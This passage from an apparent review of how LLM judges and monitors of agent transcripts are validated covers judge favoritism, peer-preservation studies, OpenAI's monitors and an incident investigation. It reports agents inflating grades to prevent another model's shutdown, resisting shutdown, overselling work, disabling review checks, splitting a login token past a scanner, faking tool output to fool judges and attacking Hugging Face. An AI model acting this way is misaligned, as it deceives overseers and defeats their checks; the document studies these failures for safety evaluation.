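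Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. The results are based on multiple-choice questions, and because they are correlations, they don't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

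*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accurate models make more similar errors. It also found more similar errors among models that share a developer or a base architecture, which Hossain and colleagues mostly did not find. A judge from another developer is therefore worth trying, but evaluators have to measure whether its errors differ.

#### Two judges that agree

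Those studies used short questions, but *BAITBENCH* provides evidence from agent runs. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs (kappa 0.87). This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two judges that make all the same mistakes agree on every run.

To check the judges, people labeled 31 runs without seeing the verdicts. In 25 of these, the human label and both verdicts were clear, and each judge matched the human label on 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, and 18 of those shared verdicts matched the human label. Each judge therefore made six apparent errors, five of them on the same runs as the other judge. If the errors had been unrelated, only one or two would have coincided.

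*BAITBENCH* used mostly difficult cases for this check, so the judges' consensus is probably right far more often across all runs than the 78% found here. Judges are also more likely to make the same mistakes on difficult cases. Because the sample is small, the consensus could be right anywhere from 58% to 90% of the time even on cases this hard. A random sample of runs on which the judges agreed would have given a better estimate of how often they are right when they agree.

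### Favoritism toward related models

A judge that gives high scores to runs from its own model family may be right, because those runs may be better. Differences in a judge's accuracy can also be misleading evidence of bias. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of models that evaluate agents, a Nemotron model was 15.7 percentage points less accurate when judging its own runs than when judging other agents' runs. But 25 evaluators averaged 65.1% accuracy on Nemotron's runs, compared with 74.9% on gpt-oss-120b's. The gap is poor evidence of bias because Nemotron's runs were harder to judge in general.

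*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, allows for both the quality of the runs and the judge's general strictness by using other judges as a reference:

excess = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for others)

A judge's self-favoritism can be measured as the gap between its average scores for its own runs and for other agents' runs, minus the same gap in the other judges' scores. If a judge gives its own runs an average of 8 and other agents' runs 6, while the other judges give them 7 and 6, the excess is 1 point. Grok 4.5 had an excess of only 0.11 points. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. *K-Bench* could not determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognized a related model or simply disagreed about quality.

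Other studies of agents found clearer favoritism:

- In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handle customer complaints. Each gave its largest advantage to its own family, though GPT-5's was much smaller than the others'.
- In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 may have been too generous to Claude agents, or GPT-5.5 too harsh. The ranking of the agents hardly changed.
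- In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the same pairs of coding runs, one by each of them. Each preferred its own family's run in 18% of comparisons, while each preferred the other's in only 5%. Half of this favoritism came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with.

These judges were rating quality. Judges may have less room for favoritism when they look for specific misbehavior and have good evidence of it. The judges in *BAITBENCH* could see whether each agent's improvement survived on hidden test data. Their counts give these flag rates:

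| Agents | Flagged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 70.0% | 75.6% | 5.6 |
| GPT | 48.9% | 51.1% | 2.2 |
| Other families | 48.6% | 53.3% | 4.7 |

GPT-5.4 flagged more runs overall than Claude Opus 4.6, so favoritism is measured against the 4.7-point gap between them on other families' agents. Relative to that gap, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.8 points more lenient toward Claude agents, and GPT-5.4 was 2.5 points more lenient toward its own runs. Both differences are in the direction of favoritism, but neither is statistically significant, and GPT-5.4's leniency could be zero or nearly 5 points. GLM-5.2, a third judge whose family had no agents in the test, flagged 59.5% of runs, close to the other two judges' average of 57.1%. Favoritism therefore cannot explain the high rate of reward hacking, though it could affect a close comparison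 between agents.

A shared mistake could also produce a clear excess, so the excess alone does not show that a judge recognizes models from its own family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference counts as favoritism, which excludes errors the judge makes simply because the question is hard. An equivalent test for transcripts would compare a judge's misses on its own family's hacks with its misses on equally subtle hacks by an unrelated agent.

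#### Hiding the agent's identity

Removing the agent's name from the transcript may not be enough to prevent favoritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even when nobody told them who wrote each answer. Revealing the identities reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges may have recognized their own style or favored the content for the same reasons that led them to write it.

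By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when identities were hidden. The judges rated selections instead of written text, which probably left little style to recognize. Among selections of equal quality, labeling one as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding names therefore removes one source of bias but leaves any that comes from the text itself.

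Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of whether labels bias judges of agent transcripts. Judges scored how safely an agent had behaved after being told that it was either Claude or another leading model. A small Claude model had actually produced all the transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them more leniently when it believed the agent was Claude, especially when reminded that Haiku is also a Claude model. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, scores under the two labels differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The Opus results are reassuring about labels, but the test can't show whether judges favor transcripts whose style they recognize, because Anthropic designed it so that judges would not be reading their own work.

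### Models that review their own actions

Developers sometimes ask an agent to check its own work in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this changes the verdict. Models wrote fixes for software problems and rated whether the fixes were correct, and the researchers checked the fixes by running the software's tests.

| Where the model rated its own fix | AUROC |
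|---|---|
| In a new conversation, as code supplied by the user | 0.99 |
| In answer to a follow-up question | 0.92 |
| In the same response that contained the fix | 0.89 |

The ratings became less accurate mainly because models gave higher marks to their own incorrect fixes. In one test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve a change it had written when the conversation attributed the change to it. The largest shifts were in simulated office tasks, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had apparently leaked them itself. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

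Stating that the model had written the code made little difference alone, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own turns of the conversation, but it was much weaker if another model had written the code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept an AUROC of 0.99 on another model's code even when the conversation presented that code as its own. A developer who validates a self-checking agent on a fixed set of other models' transcripts would therefore miss the problem.

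This bias is easy to avoid, because a judge can read the transcript in a new conversation, as most of the judges in earlier sections did. The experiments used short, simple conversations, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a long agent run. Khullar and colleagues say the failure resembles collusion but can occur without scheming. Their result also means that a judge's leniency toward its own actions is weak evidence that it intends to protect itself.

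### Taking the agent's side

A judge can also be persuaded by the transcript it is reading, whichever agent produced it. METR's investigators, quoted by Hall and Thompson, warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. In milder examples from the earlier experiments, judges in the TRACE tests excused agents that openly described their shortcuts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at finding false claims of success when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

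This is hard to tell from favoritism if the judge and the agent come from the same company, as they did in METR's investigation. Evaluators can separate the two by giving the judge honest and misbehaving runs from several model families, each in two versions, one with the agent's explanations and one with only its commands and their results. If removing the explanations makes the judge stricter toward misbehaving runs from every family, but not toward honest ones, it was relying too much on what the agents wrote. If the judge remains lenient only toward agents from its own family, favoritism is more likely.

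### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would give a failing agent a passing grade to prevent its shutdown. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an account of an independent replication, describes the design. In one scenario, a "critic" model scored 20 outputs from another agent and had information that a low total would lead to the agent's removal. The outputs were bad enough to fail. In another, the critic graded the agent's financial results. The company had only losses, so its guidelines required a C, which would trigger a shutdown.

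The critics also learned from files, instructions or a stored memory how well the other agent had worked with them. This history included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In other scenarios, the critic could disable the shutdown mechanism or copy the agent's weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server. The study covered eight leading models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that none of the instructions asked the models to protect anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

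The replication tested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, in which models protected an agent more if it had been a good partner. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. With 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history, a measured rate of 20% could reflect a true rate from 11% to 33%. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In a separate test of the small model OLMo-3-7B, the rates of four kinds of protective behavior added up to between 15% and 18%, depending on the stage of training.

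Two findings suggest that some models knew they were doing something wrong. Some critics graded accurately when told that people were monitoring them and inflated scores otherwise. When Kimi K2.5 saved another model's weights against instructions, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification in its reasoning.

Neither finding proves an intention to protect a fellow AI. The monitored critics were told they would be retrained or replaced if they disobeyed, so they may have been responding to that threat. GPT-4.1-mini classified Kimi's reasoning, and the justification a model writes may not be what caused its action. The scenarios also made the relationship and the shutdown unusually prominent, which may have led models to act out a familiar story about loyalty.

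The replication tested loyalty between AIs more directly by replacing the agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and keeping everything else the same. Across four models, critics protected people about as much as they protected AI agents. This counts against a special loyalty to AI and fits a general reluctance to harm a good colleague. In either case, people relying on the grade get an equally false result.

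Other results also don't fit a simple account of deliberate strategy. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more protective behavior than larger ones. More reasoning increased protective behavior in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also found large differences between models. The four models tested responded to shutdown decisions by overriding the instruction, refusing openly or complying. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of trials when no other model was involved and in 43% when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2% and 83%. These rates measure self-protection, not how often a judge would falsify a verdict about another agent.

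A judge could in principle coordinate with the agent it judges, but the critics in these experiments had a much simpler incentive to mislead, because they had information about who would suffer from a low grade. Many transcript judges don't get this information, and omitting it from their prompts has no downside.

### Which tests expose which problem

Human labels can reveal favoritism if evaluators report the judge's recall and false positive rate separately for each agent family. An overall figure can hide it. For example, a judge that catches 95% of misbehaving runs from other families but only 75% from its own has an overall recall of 85% if the two groups are the same size. Evaluators need about 200 misbehaving runs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80%. MALT is too small for this, with 98 natural reward-hacking runs and an uneven mix of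 agents.

Planted cases make the comparison fairer. Evaluators can insert the same hack into runs by several agents, so differences in recall are less likely to arise because one agent's hacks are subtler than another's. Planted cases can also reveal errors that all judges share, because the correct answer does not depend on any judge. But if a model invents the hacks, it may leave out the kinds that models fail to recognize. It is better to plant hacks that people found after judges had missed them, such as the slowed clock that o4-mini missed.

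Judges from developers other than the agent's are most useful for detecting favoritism. If only judges from the agent's own developer pass a run, a person should read it. When every judge passes a run, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests, because they may share errors. People therefore still need to read a random sample of those runs.

Hiding the agents' names from the judge protects against bias from those names, but evaluators can learn more by switching them, as Anthropic did. To test for bias from style, evaluators can have an unrelated model rewrite all agents' messages in the same style, leaving commands and results unchanged. If a judge is lenient toward agents from its own model family before the rewriting but not after, it was probably responding to their style.

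Testing for collusion requires a different comparison, one that distinguishes a judge that conceals misbehavior from one that cannot recognize it. Evaluators can show the judge the same planted hack with and without a stated consequence for the agent, and with and without a statement that people will check the verdict. Missing the hack in every version suggests that the judge cannot recognize it, while missing it only when the agent has something to lose suggests that the judge is protecting the agent. A judge that passes may still behave differently in real use if it recognized the test, so people also need to check ordinary verdicts without telling the judge.

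## Judges in deployment and in an incident investigation

Once a judge is in use, people usually read few of the runs it doesn't flag, so published accounts of deployed judges tend to contain more information about precision than about recall.

### OpenAI's deception monitor for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a judge that checks chains of thought for deception. A response counts as deceptive if the answer to the user misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the judge flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI estimated the judge's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

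OpenAI does not say who labeled this dataset, how large it was or what share of it was deceptive. The share matters because precision depends on it. If half the conversations had been deceptive, the two figures would imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 20% of the benign ones, yet in real use it flagged only 2.1% of all responses. So either deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the dataset, or its benign conversations were much harder to judge than ordinary ones.

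The judge's precision in real use could therefore be well above or below 81%. The table assumes 84% recall and shows how the results change with the false positive rate.

| False positive rate in real use | True deception rate, o3 | True deception rate, gpt-5-thinking | Precision on gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 53% |
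| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 5% |

If the judge's error rates were the same for both models, false alarms made the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking look smaller than it was. A difference in recall could instead have made it look larger. If the judge had caught 84% of o3's deception but only 37% of gpt-5-thinking's, the flag rate would have fallen by the same amount even if both models deceived equally often.

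OpenAI's tests with constructed tasks make that explanation unlikely. In one, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, so a model could answer only by inventing what the chart showed. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive and 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. But OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when something like an image was missing, so this gap probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use.

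The precision and recall figures also combine minor and serious deception. In the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, it decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required it. In many of these cases, it had no relevant source to cite. A judge could reach 84% recall by catching common, minor cases like these while missing many of the rare, serious ones.

The card gives more detail about how people checked another judge, which looks for factual errors. People independently assessed claims that this judge had extracted from responses, and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had, so its accuracy may well be above 75%. But inspecting disagreements cannot reveal mistakes that the judge and the people both made, or false claims that the judge never extracted.

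### OpenAI's monitors for its own agents

OpenAI also uses judges on its internal agents. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, which the system sent to safety and security staff for review. Many of these came from employees testing the system.

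A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read them all. It also means the system raised a moderate alert on at most about one run in 10,000, so its false positive rate at that level must be very low.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is a useful check, because a good monitor should catch what employees can see for themselves, but it does not show that the monitor's recall is 100%. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 runs. Employees report 50 of these, mostly the blatant ones, and the monitor flags all 50 and another 150 that nobody reported. OpenAI could truthfully make the same statement about this monitor, although its recall would be 20%.

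The share of employee reports that the monitor flags would estimate its recall only if those reports were typical of all misbehavior. They probably aren't, because employees are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a quietly weakened test, and a judge may be too. Even for the kind of case employees report, if they had reported ten and the monitor had flagged them all, its recall could be as low as 74%. If they had reported a hundred and the monitor had flagged them all, its recall would be at least 97%.

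Reading unflagged runs at random would be a slow way to find the misses. If one unflagged run in 10,000 contained moderately serious misbehavior, the monitor would have missed at least 1,000 cases, yet people would need to read about 30,000 random unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The deliberate tests are more practical because the testers know how many times they tried to trigger an alert. The share of those attempts that the monitor flagged would measure its recall, though only for the kinds of misbehavior the testers thought of.

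OpenAI built the later monitor described above, which follows a whole run and can pause it, after a long-running model had repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

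OpenAI gives no counts for this test, and the model may not have repeated its original actions in the replay. OpenAI built the monitor in response to these incidents, so the test shows that the monitor closed known gaps but shows little about whether it would catch unfamiliar misbehavior.

Whether the misses were minor is also debatable. In one, the model found that its commands were hanging and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out before running. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to other employees. "Low severity" is a fair description of the harm done, but a less convincing one of what the model was willing to do.

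### Severe cases in real coding sessions

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used judges to estimate how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers about 8,600 sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. One judge looked for "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The other looked for "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without the user's permission.

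| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Across both sets of sessions, the rate is about 1.1% for each behavior. Transluce summarizes these results as about 2% for each, but that is true only of SWE-chat.

Transluce counted a case as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one example, a project required a reviewer's approval before code could enter its main version. The agent switched off the requirement, added its own code and switched the requirement back on. In another, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented decisions for all 16 questions and saved them as the user's own. The user later asked where the decisions had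 come from.

#### How Transluce built and checked its judges

Claude Fable drafted the judges' instructions from short descriptions and annotated transcripts, and Transluce's staff reviewed and rewrote the drafts. For overselling, the judge must list the agent's claims about its work, look for evidence of each in the transcript, and leave out any claim whose uncertainty the agent disclosed. If the agent says the tests passed but never ran any, the missing test run is enough evidence of overselling. The judge must also mark verdicts that could easily have gone the other way.

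Staff then ran the instructions on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe and revised the wording. They also compared the verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts. After several rounds, they added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which argued against each severe flag and then decided whether to overturn it. Staff reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the main judge, Claude Opus 5.

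*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* states that these steps were mainly meant to avoid false alarms in severe cases. They do little to find cases the judge missed. A hundred random sessions would contain only one or two severe cases of each behavior, and the second model read only sessions the judge had already flagged as severe. The hand-labeled transcripts could have revealed misses, but there were too few of them to measure recall precisely.

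Transluce's own sessions provide indirect evidence that the judges raise few false alarms. The evasion judge flagged at most one of 3,671 sessions as severe, so even if that flag was wrong, its false positive rate on those sessions is probably no higher than about 0.13%. If the rate were similar on SWE-chat, false alarms would account for only a small part of the 1.9%. But the rate could be higher there, because some SWE-chat users had set up elaborate review rules, and an agent can only appear to evade a check if there is one.

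One of those users accounts for almost half of the severe evasion cases. This user gave agents many explicit rules, such as one that only certain agents could write to a log, and the agents broke several. Without these cases, the rate in SWE-chat would be roughly 1%. A confidence interval that treats every session as independent is therefore too narrow, and the overall rate depends heavily on who contributed to the dataset.

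Some misbehavior was too hard to judge. An agent may say that its code is ready when it never started a required review, and a judge can confirm the omission only by searching the whole transcript. Transluce found that larger models could sometimes do this, but it decided not to measure laziness, partly because neglect was so hard to prove. It could also be unclear whether a user had consented to what the agent did. One agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections, but the user kept giving it more work and may have been happy to skip the usual process.

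### An ordering agent read from start to finish

To measure recall directly, people have to read every run, including those the judge passed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, did this for an agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands in Southeast Asia. The agent was in commercial use, but the conversations were generated tests for a Singapore coffee brand, in English and Mandarin. Most of the faults were quality problems, and nothing suggests that the agent meant to mislead anyone. For example, it put items in the cart that nobody had ordered, or failed to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

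The judge appears to perform very poorly in the study's two main results. In one batch, human reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the system marked none as failing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

We can learn almost nothing about the judge from the second result, though, because the system's final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or violated a fixed rule. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes could not affect the outcome. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check did fail 121, all because the agent had not responded.

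The first result is also hard to interpret. The 100 conversations include the ones in the first batch, so the pass-or-fail check cannot have caught the two problems there. The system presumably caught them through the judge's scores, which the software records separately. The result also counts recurring problems rather than faulty conversations. If the two problems caught occurred much more often than the other seven, the system could have caught most of the faulty conversations. With only nine problems, even the share of problems caught could be anywhere from 6% to 55%.

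Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge often detected the faults but had no suitable category for them. It could score only whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalized its answers. Half of the 30 recurring problems found across all batches, such as losing track of the cart or ignoring an allergy, fit none of these categories. The judge filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under the brand's tone. Similarly, in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Gemini usually mentioned the extra orders in its explanation but did not flag the run.

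The notes are weaker evidence than this argument suggests, because nobody reports checking how many were right. In a separate exercise, two people who could not see the judge's output labeled 80 conversations for defects. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. The judge had written notes on 57% of conversations. If the two samples are comparable, at most about a third of those notes are on conversations where either person would have found a defect. People miss defects too, so more of the notes may be right than this suggests, but the judge may also write notes on many conversations that have no defect.

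That exercise also tested how reliable the human labels were. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.61, and in seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect. Only one analyst had reviewed the batch of 100 conversations, so the true number of defects there is probably higher than 23.

The study also rates how well the judge caught different kinds of fault, though it gives no numbers. The judge did best on faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, and worst on those that required comparing distant messages. In one test, a customer asked for the price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine and then said "just confirm my order". To decide whether the agent handled this correctly, the judge had to connect the last message with an offer made three turns earlier. Much agent misconduct can also be detected only by connecting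 distant steps.

### From an alert to an attack

Software ignored the judge's output in the ordering system, but people can also dismiss a good alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Even a perfect measurement of the tool's recall would not have revealed this weakness in the response, because the tool had flagged the activity.

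OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that its production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is plausible. According to METR, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its cyberattack classifiers during these tests, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, which gave a working system many chances to detect it. But detecting this attack would be weak evidence of high recall in general. The agents shared plans and tools, so statistically they are closer to one case than to 700. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments.

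### The Hugging Face investigation

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of breaking into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got one often looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents found each other on a message board they were not supposed to have. Many of them came to believe Hugging Face's systems held information about the scorer, and this belief became the main reason for the attack.

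Semafor estimated that the 1,300 transcripts were as long as 10,000 novels, or about eight novels each. Reading ten hours a day at seven hours a novel, the three investigators could together have read three or four transcripts in their six days at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, with about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could and read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves. The analysis agents had picked most of the excerpts,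 though some were random.

#### Errors found late

The investigators overlooked some of the analysis agents' mistakes for a long time. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

The most important miss was faked tool results. Some agents had found ways to change what their transcripts showed, so that a command appeared to return a result it had not produced. An early search for deception did not detect this. The investigators discovered it in follow-up work on their third visit, and a search specifically for tampering then led them to 96 transcripts with faked results, about 7% of the total.

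The true figure is probably higher, because this search also missed cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following the faking because it was complicated and ran in the background. These misses cannot be used to estimate the search's recall, because the investigators did not find them by checking a random sample.

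Estimates also changed with the definition. A search using a narrow definition found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, found about 50%.

#### Excuses for the attackers

The investigators' warning that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view rests partly on one case. An agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had received approval from "the board".

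The board was the message board the agents were using to plan their attack. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job. The second agent also suggested that the attacker might have thought the project's owner had approved. Both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the second could easily repeat the first's bias.

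A charitable reading is sometimes right. In another case, an attacking agent considered a method that would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent pointed out that the attacker was trying to get past an automated filter, so the phrase did not show an intention to deceive people. The investigators wanted to know whether the agents had tried to deceive people or only software, and they concluded that attempts to deceive people were rare. If GPT-5.6 Sol was too charitable, this conclusion is among the most likely to be wrong.

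GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it, and almost all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators saw no specific sign that their analysis agents had lied, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading so many examples of agents working together against the rules might make the analysis agents more likely to do the same. The investigation cannot distinguish between analysis agents lying to protect the agents they were analyzing and the simpler tendency to believe whatever a transcript says.

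#### Records that agents had altered

The agents tampered with their transcripts because they had seen the ExploitGym paper and believed that a judge model would read them to check how each agent had obtained its answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check. Many agents could already work out the correct answer by illegitimate means, so they tried to make it look as if they had found it through the intended flaw.

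The techniques improved over a few days. At first, agents could only add false text before a command's real output. Later, they could suppress the real output, and eventually they could make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

This undermines an assumption behind most of the methods described so far, that the results in a transcript are real. Evaluators can tell a judge to distrust the agent's messages, or remove the agent's reasoning and leave only commands and results. Neither precaution works if the agent has faked the results. A more capable judge might not help either, because a well-made fake may leave no sign in the transcript. Only a record that the agent cannot reach, such as a log kept outside its machine, can show what really ran.

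All the successful fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents had to prepare each one with actions visible in the transcript. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, though a successful one would, by design, be hard to find. They argue that if agents had managed to erase all evidence of their tampering, some less successful attempts should also have turned up. The investigation relied heavily on the agents' reasoning, which none of them seem to have tried to disguise.

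#### Which findings had independent support

The investigators could check some of the results against other records. They had a copy of the message board as well as the transcripts, so they could test whether important transcripts were missing. They took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent search for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely source for another six. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts had gaps, so they contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

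This test was valuable because earlier datasets had been badly incomplete. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with up to about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A similar tracing exercise suggested that these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. Even a perfect judge would have missed the rest, because those transcripts were not in the dataset.

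The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action took place. They tested their method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the surrounding ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, which confirmed that the method was accurate to within a few minutes.

The investigators had no comparable check on their findings about why agents acted as they did, so they depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to choose the right passages and explain them fairly. They believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors and written more useful reports.

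METR argues that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. The length of the transcripts supports this, since three people reading at the pace assumed above would need more than six years, without a day off, to read them all. Using AI was therefore reasonable, and it produced leads that people could confirm, including the faked tool results. The argument gives much less support to findings that something was rare or absent, because those findings depend on how much GPT-5.6 Sol missed, which the investigators could not measure.

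## What validation should be required before a judge is used

METR's investigators had no practical alternative to an unvalidated judge, but most people who use judges have more time. They can measure a judge's errors beforehand and reject it if the errors are too serious. However, researchers have no generally accepted standard for how accurate a judge must be, and each standard they use or have proposed would let some bad judges through.

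| Standard | What a judge must do | A bad judge that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa cut-off | Reach a fixed kappa, such as 0.61 | One that flags 39% of benign runs |
| Human-level agreement | Agree with people as well as they agree with each other | An inaccurate one, if people disagree a lot |
| Alternative annotator test | Match a group of people about as well as one of its members does | One that never flags anything, if misbehavior is rare |
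| Limits fixed in advance | Stay within stated error rates | One that was lucky on a small sample |
| Reviewer capacity | Raise no more false alarms than staff can read | One that misses most misbehavior |

### Kappa cut-offs and human-level agreement

Many papers interpret kappa using a verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. Landis and Koch described the scale's boundaries as arbitrary. A fixed cut-off also does not account for how strongly kappa depends on the sample's base rate.

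Always using an evenly split sample would not solve the problem. On such a sample, kappa equals recall minus the false positive rate, so a judge that catches all misbehavior but flags 39% of benign runs scores 0.61. If only 1% of runs involve misbehavior, fewer than 3% of that judge's flags would be correct. The admission rule in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reduces this risk by setting both a minimum kappa and a limit on wrong accusations.

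Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. But if people do badly, matching them is too low a standard. In Smith and colleagues' study, for example, human agreement was low enough for a judge to pass despite getting 24% of questions wrong. If 1% of 10,000 runs contained misbehavior, a judge with that error rate would raise almost 2,400 false alarms.

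### The alternative annotator test

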